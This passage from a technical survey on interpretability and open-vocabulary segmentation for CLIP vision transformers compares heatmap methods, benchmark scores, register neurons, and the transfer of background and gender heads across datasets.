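This time the mask covers the whole duck. The example is invented, but Gandelsman and colleagues saw the same difference in real pictures. The head-based maps highlighted the most distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron maps covered more of it.

The likely reason is that a token contribution depends on attention weights, which add up to 1 across the patches in each head, so more weight on one patch leaves less for the others. If the bill is enough to recognise a duck, the heads can give the body little weight. A neuron's activation is computed separately for each patch, so a "duck" neuron can be active on every patch of the bird at once. The trade-off between patches may help in *TraceCLIP*'s pointing test, which only uses the single best patch.

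Because step 1 takes the absolute value, a neuron that pushes the image vector away from "duck" can also make the list, and its activations then count in favour of the mask.

Neurons did only slightly better than heads. On ViT-B/32, neurons reached an mIoU of 59.0% and an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 58.1% and 76.5% for the heads' token contributions. A lead of 0.9 mIoU points on one model is weak evidence that neurons are better for this task in general. Both methods did much better than the next-best one, the model's raw attention weights, which reached an mIoU of 49.8%.

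### Why the published tables can't be merged

Published scores for this benchmark can't be combined into a single ranking, because the same method can score differently in different papers. The next table compares scores from three papers. The last column comes from *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025), which segments with an image generator instead of CLIP. LRP, rollout and Grad-CAM are older ways of tracing an output back to the picture, and DINO is a vision transformer trained without captions. All figures are mIoU in per cent.

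| Method | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | *ConceptAttention* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 33.57 | 35.8 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 40.71 | 35.5 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 40.64 | 42.6 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 49.8 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 39.3 | 40.82 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.47 | 49.1 | 61.95 |
| Token contributions | 54.50 | 58.1 | 54.50 |
| Neurons | – | 59.0 | – |
| DINO attention | – | – | 69.44 |
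| *ConceptAttention* | – | – | 71.04 |

Partial LRP's scores range from 35.5% to 57.94%, a far larger difference than the one between heads and neurons. In the last column, Chefer's method scores higher than token contributions. But all three scores for token contributions, including accuracy and mAP, are identical to those in the 2023 paper, while the scores of the other CLIP methods have changed. Helbling and colleagues probably copied that row and re-ran the rest, in which case the two methods were not tested under the same conditions.

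The set-ups differ. Helbling and colleagues shorten class names to one word, such as "dog" for "Maltese dog", and cut the heatmap at its mean. *LeGrad* (2024) cuts it at 0.5 instead, and reports 58.7% for its gradient-based method, which beats token contributions in the paper's own comparison. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) keeps only 3,535 of the 4,276 pictures. The choice of CLIP model also matters, if only because ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel picture into just 49 patches.

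*ConceptAttention*'s 71.04% is nevertheless well above any CLIP-based result in these papers. The method adds noise to a photograph and runs it through Flux, an image generator, together with the words to locate. It then compares the attention outputs for each patch with those for each word. The words include the object's name and fixed background terms such as "grass" and "sky", and a softmax makes each word's score for a patch relative to the others. Without the softmax, the result drops to 64.95%. The CLIP methods have no background words, so some of the gap may come from scoring the object against them rather than from Flux.

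DINO scores 69.44% on ImageNet-Segmentation, higher than every CLIP method in the table, even though its attention map doesn't depend on the object's name. Most of the photographs show one central object, so a method can do well by finding whatever stands out. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method can locate a named object.

### CHILI: separating the object from its context

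A heatmap for "tail" may light up even when the cat's tail is out of view, because the rest of the cat suggests one. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in systems that score a picture for a list of concepts, then predict its class from the scores. Such a system explains its predictions properly only if a high score for "tail" means a tail is visible in the picture.

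On ImageNet, pictures of the same class had an average CLIP score for a given part of 19.35 when the part was visible and 19.18 when it wasn't, while pictures of an unrelated class scored 14.82. On bird photographs, the pictures without the part scored slightly higher (15.61 against 15.58). The scores depended mostly on the kind of object and hardly at all on whether the part was visible.

Their method, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), starts from the heatmap of each head and works as follows:

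1. Smooth the heatmap with a median filter, which removes isolated patches with extreme values.
2. On pictures with known outlines, mark the patches above the map's mean and compute the IoU with the true region.
3. Give the head the weight w = average of 1 − exp(−α · IoU), where α is a constant.
4. Multiply the head's smoothed map by w to get its "object" part, and by 1 − w to get its "context" part.
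5. Add up the object parts of all heads.

With α = 2, a head whose maps usually overlap the object with an IoU of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.70, while one with an IoU of 0.1 gets 0.18.

The "object" and "context" parts of a head's map are less distinct than their names suggest. CHILI gives each head one weight, so both parts have exactly the same shape. It can reduce the weight of heads whose maps tend to fall outside the object, but it can't separate a duck from the water within a single head. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge assuming that each head has one role, which is doubtful because many CLIP heads carry several concepts.

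CHILI raised mIoU for whole objects to 60.22%, from 57.14% with unweighted token contributions. The gain for parts of objects was smaller, from 46.17% to 47.74%. CHILI learns its weights from images with ground-truth outlines, whereas none of the methods it was compared with learns from outlines. A gain of three points is modest given that extra information, although the model itself needs no retraining.

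The test with misleading context is harder. It measures how often a picture with the part scores higher than a picture of the same class without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Pictures | All contributions | Locate-Then-Correct | CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 0.495 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| Monuments | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Birds | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.533 |

CHILI does best, but it still gets about four out of ten pairs wrong on ImageNet and nearly half wrong on birds. Some of these errors may occur because pictures without the part are often close-ups, which can raise the CLIP score for other reasons. Using the object scores to predict classes lowered accuracy by at most 0.75 points on the three datasets.

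### An accurate mask can hide what the model used

All these scores compare a heatmap with an outline of the object, which is the right test for cutting the duck out of the photograph but the wrong one for finding out why the model answered "duck".

Suppose the model recognises a waterbird mainly by the water. A faithful heatmap, one that marks what the answer depended on, would highlight the water and get a very low mIoU. A heatmap that covered exactly the bird would get a perfect mIoU but wouldn't show that the model relied on the water.

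CHILI is designed to follow the object's outline more closely. It turns down heads that attend to the surroundings, which produces a better mask, but the mask no longer explains CLIP's original score. It does explain the new score that Kazmierczak and colleagues compute from the object parts, so a system that uses only that score can fairly show the mask as its explanation. A mask from Flux or DINO can't explain CLIP's answer, however accurate it is, because it comes from another model.

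Token contributions are arguably more faithful because they add up to the part of the score that comes through attention. After step 3 of the head-based recipe, though, they explain why the score for "duck" is higher than for an average class, rather than why it is high. A patch token may also hold information from elsewhere in the image. The neuron maps are less directly tied to the score, since they show where the chosen neurons fire even if no later head passes their output on.

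### Hiding a region and measuring the drop

Hiding a region tests more directly whether the model relies on it. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, CVPR 2026) introduces a method that does this, called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI groups an image's patches by the similarity of their tokens, for example into seven clusters. For each cluster, it blocks attention to those patches in every layer and head, runs the model again, and records how far the similarity between image and text falls. It then divides that drop by the sum of the drops for all clusters and assigns the result to every patch in the cluster as its importance.

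Suppose the image's similarity with "duck" is 0.30. Removing the duck lowers it to 0.22, removing the water lowers it to 0.26, and removing the sky leaves it unchanged. The drops are 0.08, 0.04 and 0, so the duck gets 2/3 of the importance and the water 1/3. Unlike a token contribution, this measure includes effects through all later layers, but it requires one extra run per cluster.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the heatmaps with deletion and insertion tests, which don't need an outline of the object. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with random noise, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important, about 0.5% of the picture at a time until half was replaced. If the heatmap marks what the model relies on, accuracy should drop early. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals the most important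 pixels first, so higher is better.

| Method | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.171 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 |

CCI beat Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method designed for CLIP, on all three. The deletion test somewhat favors CCI, because CCI chooses regions by the damage that hiding them causes, and the test measures nearly the same thing. CCI also marks whole regions, and noise over a whole region probably hides more than the same amount scattered across the picture. The comparison doesn't include the head-based or neuron-based maps, so how they would do on these tests is unknown.

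Comparing a faithful heatmap with an accurate mask can show whether a mistake came from the background. Agarwal and colleagues computed the CCI heatmap for the class that the model wrongly chose and compared it with an outline from GroundedSAM, a segmentation system that takes text prompts. The background caused only 9.1% of ViT-B/16's errors on ImageNet. In another 46.6%, the model focused on the object but confused it with a similar one, such as a chimpanzee with a siamang.

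They found much the same on CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to test whether models rely on backgrounds. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one, but the background accounted for similar shares of the errors, 6.23% and 7.26%. Correct answers can also depend on the background, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The model recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by the water around it.

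These percentages depend on what counts as background. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM for the named class and for "foreground objects", so a bucket that distracts the model from the subject counts as foreground. The low figures include scenery such as grass and water, but not other objects that often appear alongside the subject.

The shares of errors due to scenery also rise when the picture changes. In photographs edited to put the same objects in front of 20 different backgrounds, scenery accounted for 15.6% of the errors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Shrinking the object as well raised this to 33.9%. In one example, the model recognised an African elephant on a railway track at normal size but called it a freight car when it was shrunk, and the heatmap moved from the elephant to the surroundings.

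## Labelling every pixel with free-form class names

A street photograph shows road, sky, cars and people at once, and a user may want to outline all of them. In open-vocabulary semantic segmentation, the user supplies a list of class names in ordinary words, and the program assigns one of them to every pixel. The simplest way to do this with CLIP is to compare each patch's final vector xᵢ with the text vector t of every class and pick the best match:

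label of patch i = the class c with the highest cos(xᵢ, t_c)

The program then interpolates the scores between patches to get a label for each pixel. CLIP takes small square pictures, so most programs slide a window across a larger photograph and combine the scores where windows overlap.

Labelling every pixel is harder than masking one named object, because a patch of road must match "road" better than "sidewalk" and every other name on the list. mIoU now averages over all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

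### Why plain CLIP does badly

On ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes, this recipe gives an mIoU of 3.1%, while models trained on outlines often reach about 40%. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) found that CLIP often recognises what is in the picture but puts it in the wrong place. In one photograph, it swapped the labels for the flamingo and the water.

As with single objects, part of the problem is that training never compared the patch tokens' final states with text. In earlier layers, the patch tokens affect the loss only through the class token, so the network can spread information about the whole picture across them. Wang and colleagues found that the last layer's attention maps are nearly the same for every patch. If all patches average the same tokens with the same weights, they receive the same update.

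*OV-Stitcher* (Moon, Oh and Ro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 averages only 13.6% over eight benchmarks, and the larger ViT-L/14 does even worse, at 5.2%.

### Three changes to the last layer

The first widely used fix was MaskCLIP, which Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) introduced in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*. It removes the queries and keys from the last attention layer, so that each patch attends only to itself. The attention output for patch i, projected into the space shared with text, is then

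Σₕ P W(L,h) z(i,L−1)

where L is the last layer. This is the patch's contribution to the image vector through that layer, without the attention weights α. Training did shape these vectors, because the class token's update is a weighted sum of them, so they match text much better than the final states do.

A patch that sees only itself gives noisy labels, however. SCLIP lets it attend to similar patches. Normally, a head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token, and the attention from patch i to patch j depends on the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ. SCLIP compares queries with queries and keys with keys:

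attention = softmax(q qᵀ / τ) + softmax(k kᵀ / τ)

where τ is a constant. Replacing the trained query and key matrices with several random ones also gave competitive results, so the benefit seems to come from comparing like with like rather than from anything specific that the matrices learned.

Suppose a picture has three patches. The second column gives each patch's own score for "flamingo" minus its score for "water", and the other columns give this difference after attention.

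| Patch | Own score | Plain CLIP | MaskCLIP | SCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo's body | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Flamingo's leg | −0.1 | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Water | −0.6 | 0.30 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In plain CLIP, every patch uses the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so all three get the label "flamingo". MaskCLIP labels the water correctly but also labels the leg "water". In SCLIP, the body and leg patches each have a weight of 0.6 on themselves and 0.4 on each other, which corrects the leg's label.

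ClearCLIP, a 2024 method by Mengcheng Lan and colleagues, uses query-query attention and removes the last layer's MLP block and residual connection, which carries each patch's old state forward. During training, a patch's old state reaches the image vector only after an attention head has transformed it, so adding it unchanged to the patch's final vector mostly adds noise.

The next table gives Moon and colleagues' mIoU figures for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. VOC21, Context60 and COCO-Object include "background" as a class, while VOC20 and Context59 leave it out.

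| Benchmark | Classes | Plain CLIP | MaskCLIP | SCLIP | ClearCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC21 | 21 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| VOC20 | 20 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| Context60 | 60 | 7.8 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Context59 | 59 | 11.2 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| COCO-Object | 81 | 6.5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| ADE20K | 150 | 3.2 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
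| Cityscapes | 19 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 30.0 |
| Average | | 13.6 | 30.3 | 38.2 | 38.1 |

MaskCLIP only stops CLIP's last layer from mixing patches, yet it achieves about two thirds of SCLIP's gain over plain CLIP.

Later experiments point to the same cause. In *CorrCLIPv2*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the true labels to restrict attention to patches of the same class, and segmentation improved a great deal. It got steadily worse as they let patches of other classes back in, even when those patches were the most similar ones.

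*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the softmax with entmax. Softmax gives every patch some weight, however poor the match, while entmax sets low weights to exactly zero. In entmax's sparsest form, the weight for a score s is max(0, s − τ), with the threshold τ chosen to make the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, while this form gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

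Using a milder form of entmax in one layer of ViT-B/16 raised the segmentation score of query-query attention from 5.7% to 12.9% on ADE20K, but lowered the score of value-value attention from 45.3% to 42.5% on Pascal VOC. Value-value attention already put most of its weight on patches of the right class, so cutting the small weights removed useful information. Across the variants, the gain was larger when more of the original attention had gone to patches of other classes.

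### Which layers can tell patches apart

All these methods change only the last layer, although the mixing starts earlier. In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2026) measured where it starts and proposed LHT-CLIP, named after layers, heads and tokens.

They measured two things at each layer, using 1,000 training images from each of four datasets. The first, visual discriminability, is how well the similarity of two patches predicts whether they belong to the same class. It is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random same-class pair is more similar than a random pair from different classes. Suppose two same-class pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two different-class pairs have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. The same-class pair is more similar in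 three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A layer's semantic alignment is how often a patch gets the right label when its vector from that layer goes directly to the last layer's value path, as in MaskCLIP.

Alignment with text rises through the network and then levels off, while discriminability between patches rises at first and then drops sharply in the late layers. Zhou and colleagues place the drop in the last 3 of ViT-B/16's 12 layers and the last 8 of ViT-L/14's 24, though they did not measure the final layer. The drop spans more layers in ViT-L/14, which may be why plain CLIP segments worse with the larger model.

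### Abnormal tokens and register neurons

Part of the drop comes from a few patch tokens that attract attention from nearly every other patch and make the others more alike. These are the outsized tokens that Jiang and colleagues traced to a handful of neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. Zhou and colleagues found that they are also sparse, with a few very large entries and the rest near zero. They detect them with the Hoyer score of a vector x with D entries:

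H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the vector's length. The score is 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0). Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 gave nearly the same segmentation results in ViT-B/16, while a threshold on vector length needed more careful tuning.

Abnormal tokens from different positions, layers and images had cosine similarities above 0.98. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these tokens act mainly as a constant offset. This can be true even though Jiang and colleagues found that such tokens in DINOv2 hold enough information to classify the picture. If two vectors share a constant part and differ in unrelated ways, a similarity of 0.98 leaves 2% of their squared length, or 14% of their length, for what varies between images. In a very long vector, that is enough for a classifier to use.

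To find the responsible neurons, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation at the outsized tokens over many images. They kept the ten neurons with the highest averages, which they call register neurons. They then added an extra token of zeros to the input. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to that token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The extra token serves the same purpose as the register tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), but those had to be included in training from the start.

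Moving the outsized activations onto patches with misleading written words cut the success rate of typographic attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the words (7.6%). This is strong evidence that a patch loses its own content when its token becomes abnormal.

For segmentation, the benefit to CLIP depends on the method. Masks made from OpenCLIP's attention maps improved from 34.7% to 40.0% mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation, but a linear classifier trained on its features for ADE20K only improved from 40.2% to 40.3%. Outsized tokens spoil a map of where the class token attends, but there are few of them, and most patches still hold usable information.

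### What LHT-CLIP changes

LHT-CLIP makes three changes and can be combined with SCLIP, ClearCLIP or similar methods:

1. **Repair abnormal tokens.** Just before the last layer, replace each abnormal token with the average of the normal tokens among its eight neighbours. Doing this earlier hurt performance, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the network needs these tokens for its own computation.
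2. **Weaken the late layers.** In layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16, or 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14, multiply a token's old state by 1.1 and each block's output by 0.9. Relative to the old state, new information then gets about 82% of its usual weight.
3. **Average similar patches.** Use selected attention heads to decide which patches belong together, then average their vectors.

For the third change, Zhou and colleagues computed the AUC of each head's output in every layer except the last. They averaged each head's scores over Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff and kept the ten best of these 132 heads in ViT-B/16. The method averages the ten heads' outputs for each patch, rather than amplifying the heads inside the network. It then uses these averages to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, sets similarities below 0.7 to zero, and uses the rest as weights to average the patches'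 vectors. If a patch has similarities of 1 with itself, 0.8 with a second patch and 0.5 with a third, its new vector is 56% its old vector and 44% the second patch's.

LHT-CLIP needs no training, but it uses labelled images to choose the heads. Cityscapes is the cleanest test because none of its images were used to choose the heads or the settings. The table shows mIoU for ClearCLIP before and after adding LHT-CLIP.

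| Benchmark | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC21 | 57.0 → 63.8 | 48.7 → 62.8 |
| VOC20 | 82.3 → 85.7 | 80.0 → 85.9 |
| Context60 | 32.2 → 35.2 | 28.3 → 33.9 |
| Context59 | 35.8 → 38.8 | 29.6 → 39.0 |
| COCO-Object | 32.5 → 35.6 | 29.7 → 33.5 |
| COCO-Stuff | 24.0 → 25.8 | 19.9 → 26.1 |
| ADE20K | 17.3 → 19.2 | 15.0 → 20.3 |
| Cityscapes | 32.8 → 37.8 | 27.9 → 40.5 |
| Average | 39.2 → 42.7 | 34.9 → 42.7 |

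Scores improve on every benchmark, and by more on Cityscapes than on most, so the method didn't merely fit the datasets used to select the heads. ViT-L/14 gains more than twice as much as ViT-B/16 and catches up with it, as one would expect if ViT-L/14's late layers had caused its lower scores. Small objects remain difficult to segment because the averaging can blend them into their surroundings.

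### How much the chosen heads add

Zhou and colleagues also tested the changes separately, starting from SCLIP without the last layer's MLP block and residual connection. The results are averages over Context60, Context59, COCO-Stuff and ADE20K.

| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Repair abnormal tokens | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Weaken the late layers | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Average patches, using chosen heads | 28.4 | 28.5 |
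| Repair and weaken | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Head selection is the most useful single change on both models. By itself, it adds 0.9 points on ViT-B/16 and 3.5 on ViT-L/14. When the other two changes are already in place, it adds 0.6 and 2.0.

The exact choice of heads matters much less. On ViT-B/16, using the best 50 heads instead of the best 10 lowers the average only from 28.4% to 28.2%, and using all the heads of one well-chosen layer gives 28.0%. On ViT-L/14, anything from 10 to 100 heads gives between 28.2% and 28.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from using the middle of the network to group patches, and only a few tenths of a point from picking individual heads. The paper does not compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. The 11th head in the 6th layer, which is the paper's example of consistently strong discriminability, is not among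 the ten selected for ViT-B/16.

### Telling regions apart is not the same as naming them

Zhou and colleagues' best heads are in layers 4 to 9 of ViT-B/16 and layers 2 to 16 of ViT-L/14, counting from one. The ViT-L/14 heads that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "colours" or "letters" are all in the last four layers. The two lists can't be compared head by head, because Gandelsman and colleagues used different trained weights and looked only at late heads. Still, Zhou and colleagues' ranking included the late heads, except those in the last layer, and none made the top 30.

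TextSpan describes what a head adds to the class token and how that varies between pictures, while the AUC measures what the head adds to the patch tokens. The AUC depends only on how similar these patch outputs are to one another. If a head gives every cat patch the output (1, 0) and every sofa patch (0, 1), its AUC is a perfect 1, even if neither vector resembles the text embedding of "cat" or "sofa". Conversely, a head that encodes only colour could be easy to name but fail to separate a grey cat from a grey sofa.

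So a high AUC makes a head useful for drawing boundaries, but doesn't imply that ablating the head would remove a particular concept. LHT-CLIP uses heads in the middle layers to group the patches and the last layer to match them with class names.

### CLIP alone and with other vision models

Many recent methods use another model for the grouping. DINO provides patch vectors that separate objects better than CLIP's, and SAM provides outlines without names. The table gives average mIoU over the eight benchmarks, as reported in Moon and colleagues' comparison. All results use OpenAI's CLIP weights.

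| Method | Models added | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-CLIP | None | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| ProxyCLIP | DINO | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Trident | DINO and SAM | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| CorrCLIP | DINO and SAM | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| OV-Stitcher | DINO and SAM | 50.7 | 51.6 |

Adding another model doesn't guarantee a better result. SC-CLIP, which repairs abnormal tokens and reuses attention patterns from earlier layers, beats ProxyCLIP on both models and matches Trident on the larger one. It also scores slightly higher than LHT-CLIP's best averages, 42.8% and 42.9%, although those come from a separate set of experiments. Zhou and colleagues called LHT-CLIP's results state of the art in the abstract of their October 2025 preprint, but the published abstract omits that claim.

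CorrCLIP and OV-Stitcher are clearly ahead because they use SAM's outlines to stop patches from attending across object boundaries. They also give every pixel inside an outline the most common label in that outline. Without this relabelling, OV-Stitcher still reaches 48.9% on ViT-B/16. Unlike CorrCLIP, OV-Stitcher also joins the sliding windows before the last attention layer, so that a patch can attend to the rest of its object in a neighbouring window.

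CorrCLIPv2, published in October 2026, gets its outlines from EntitySeg, a model trained to outline objects of any kind, and looks up similar objects in a store built from 118,000 unlabelled photographs. It averages each object's CLIP vector with those of the similar objects, which reduces the influence of the object's surroundings, such as a dark cage that makes a cat look like a fence. It scores an average of 51.0% over ten benchmarks (the eight above and two with 459 and 847 classes), against 38.0% for SC-CLIP, the best method in the comparison that uses only CLIP. CorrCLIPv2 also combines two newer CLIP models, which explains only part of the gap. In the smaller version, adding the second model raised the average by 1.9 points.

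On 22 datasets from fields such as medicine, farming and satellite imaging, CorrCLIPv2 averages 43%, compared with 32% for ClearCLIP and 37% for the best method trained on outlines. But using the store reduced accuracy on a dataset of bird species from 12% to 6%, because a collection of everyday photographs contains few examples of each species.

"Training-free" here means only that nobody trains anything new. SAM learned from a huge collection of outlined images, so these pipelines bring in the kind of knowledge that CLIP's captions didn't provide. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the outlines matter by giving the smaller version of CorrCLIPv2 the true ones, which raised its mIoU from 82.2% to 91.9% on VOC21 and from 33.2% to 46.1% on ADE20K. Good outlines nearly solve the task for VOC21's 21 classes, but the score for ADE20K's 150 classes is still less than half the maximum, and the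 remaining errors are mostly wrong names.

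## Whether the locations hold on other datasets and models

A location, or the method for finding it, can carry over in three ways. A head found using bird photographs may do the same job on other photographs. A second model may contain a head with the same role, though in a different layer and position. Or the search may work on the second model but find the concept stored differently, perhaps across dozens of components. Reusing a list of heads on new pictures requires the first kind of transfer. With a different model, one can rerun the search, if it works on that model.

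### Background heads on other animals

Yeo and colleagues tried the background edits from Waterbirds on CounterAnimal. Its easy set has 7,408 photographs of animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and its hard set has 5,926 in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The photographs show 45 kinds of animal, but the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

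For Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), they reused the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds. They also ablated the heads that a person had labelled as carrying location after reading the heads' texts. The table gives accuracy on the hard set in per cent, with the change from the unaltered model in brackets.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
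| Text-labelled heads ablated | 52.6 (−2.2) | 62.5 (−3.6) | 71.4 (−1.3) |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9 (−1.9) | 60.0 (−6.1) | 70.4 (−2.3) |
| Roboshot | 53.5 (−1.3) | 65.8 (−0.3) | 72.1 (−0.6) |
| LTC | 55.2 (+0.4) | 66.3 (+0.2) | 73.8 (+1.1) |

Ablating the text-labelled heads had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8 to 17 points, but here it made all three models worse. Ortho-Cali and Roboshot, which edit whole vectors, also lowered accuracy, so the failure isn't specific to ablating heads.

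LTC is the only method that helped, but its gain on ViT-L/14 amounts to about a dozen photographs out of 5,926. The gain may also have little to do with the heads from Waterbirds, because LTC strengthens class information as well as ablating heads. To choose which of the 1,000 classes to contrast, Yeo and colleagues used the easy set to pair each animal with the class that the model most often confuses with it, such as the arctic fox for the polar bear. When the model's first guess belongs to one of these pairs, LTC amplifies the visual differences between the two classes. That could help even a model that ignored backgrounds completely. The results for CounterAnimal don't separate this step from the ablation, so they are weak evidence that the ablated heads transfer.

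LTC may have done less harm than the text labels because it ablates fewer heads. On ViT-L/14 it ablates only one, while someone selecting heads by their text labels might remove ten or more, along with whatever else those heads encode.

There was also less to gain than on Waterbirds. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting every error the background caused on the hard set would have raised their model's accuracy by only about 3.4 points. With 1,000 classes, even a background that is unusual for the animal is often useful, because it rules out many other classes.

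If the heads encode background, ablating them should lower accuracy more on the easy photographs than on the hard ones. The published gaps between the two sets can't be used to test this, because Yeo and colleagues evidently subtracted each method's hard-set accuracy from the unaltered model's easy-set accuracy. For every method, the gap and the hard-set accuracy add up to the same total, which is 75.9% on ViT-B/16, apart from rounding.

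### Gender heads on other faces

Gender heads did better on new data. Yeo and colleagues located them with the generated pictures of workers in GenderBias-VL, then ablated the same heads on FairFace, a collection of real faces. They ranked 10,954 faces by their similarity to texts such as "A photo of a smart person", using ten adjectives that included good, evil, attractive and criminal. For each adjective, they computed MaxSkew over the top 1,000 faces:

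MaxSkew = max over genders g of log(share of g in the top 1,000 / 0.5)

The score is 0 when the two genders are equally common. The table gives the average over the ten adjectives, multiplied by 100.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Text-labelled heads ablated | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Ortho-Cali | 23.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| LTC, ablation only | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |

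If the logarithm is natural, a score of 31.3 means one gender makes up about 68% of the top 1,000, and 16.8 means about 59%. So the ablation removed roughly half of the imbalance on ViT-B/16. The share fell only from about 68% to 65% on ViT-L/14, and from 57% to 56% on ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 had less imbalance to remove, but its improvement was small even relative to that. LTC and the text labels gave identical scores on the two smaller models, probably because both picked the same heads.

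Gender may transfer better than background because the concept changes less between the datasets. GenderBias-VL and FairFace both show people labeled as men or women. Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, while CounterAnimal pairs dozens of animals with snow, grass, sky and other surroundings. A head that links water with waterbirds in the first dataset may therefore not link snow with polar bears in the second.

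Whether the locations hold may also depend on what the heads encode. For birds, Yeo and colleagues found that the heads that encode the background differed from those that link it with the bird, but for gender their two searches found the same heads. They suggest that this is because a background fills much of the picture, whereas gender is a property of the person. If a head encodes gender itself rather than a link between gender and particular jobs, ablating it should also reduce the skew for adjectives.

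Damaging the model lowers accuracy on CounterAnimal but can make the ranking of faces on FairFace more even, and Yeo and colleagues don't report how ablating random heads changes the FairFace scores. The drop on ViT-B/16 is large enough to suggest that the heads encode gender in real faces as well as generated ones, but a random control would make the case much stronger.

### How a head's output changes with the data

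Another method is to compare a head's output on two datasets without ablating anything. Maiorca's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, which includes the earlier work with Basile and colleagues, does this for ImageNet and 13 other sets of images, ranging from satellite photographs and traffic signs to random noise.

For each dataset, the method computes the principal components of the head's output. Each component has a direction of length 1 and a weight that reflects how much the output varies along it. The method pairs the two most similar directions from the two datasets, then the most similar of those left, and so on. If the r-th pair has directions u and v with weights w and w′, it contributes

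sᵣ = (u · v) w w′

The similarity of the two sets of components is

sim = √( Σᵣ sᵣ² / Σᵣ (w₁ᵣ w₂ᵣ)² )

where w₁ᵣ and w₂ᵣ are the r-th largest weights on each dataset. It equals 1 if the directions and their importance are the same on both.

Suppose a head's output varies along two directions, colour with a weight of 2 and shape with a weight of 1. On the second dataset the directions are the same but the weights are swapped. Each pair then contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so the similarity is √(8/17), or 0.69. A low similarity can therefore mean that the pictures vary differently while the head still responds to the same things.

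In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, heads in the first layers behave almost identically on every dataset, and similarity falls with depth. In the last layers, only a few heads per dataset behave much as they do on ImageNet. The seasons head, L22.H7, is one of them on photographs of scenes, traffic signs and satellite images, all of which show the outdoors. The head that Basile and colleagues associate with shades of grey, L22.H11, behaves very differently on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings. This doesn't contradict its label, because the output of a head that measures how colourful a picture is would vary little across pictures without colour.

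L23.H1's output on ImageNet resembles its output on handwritten digits and house numbers, and also its output on the random images used as a control. The similarity therefore has nothing to do with digits, and doesn't show that L23.H1 is a shared digit head. For the counting head, L23.H10, the similarity is related to digits.

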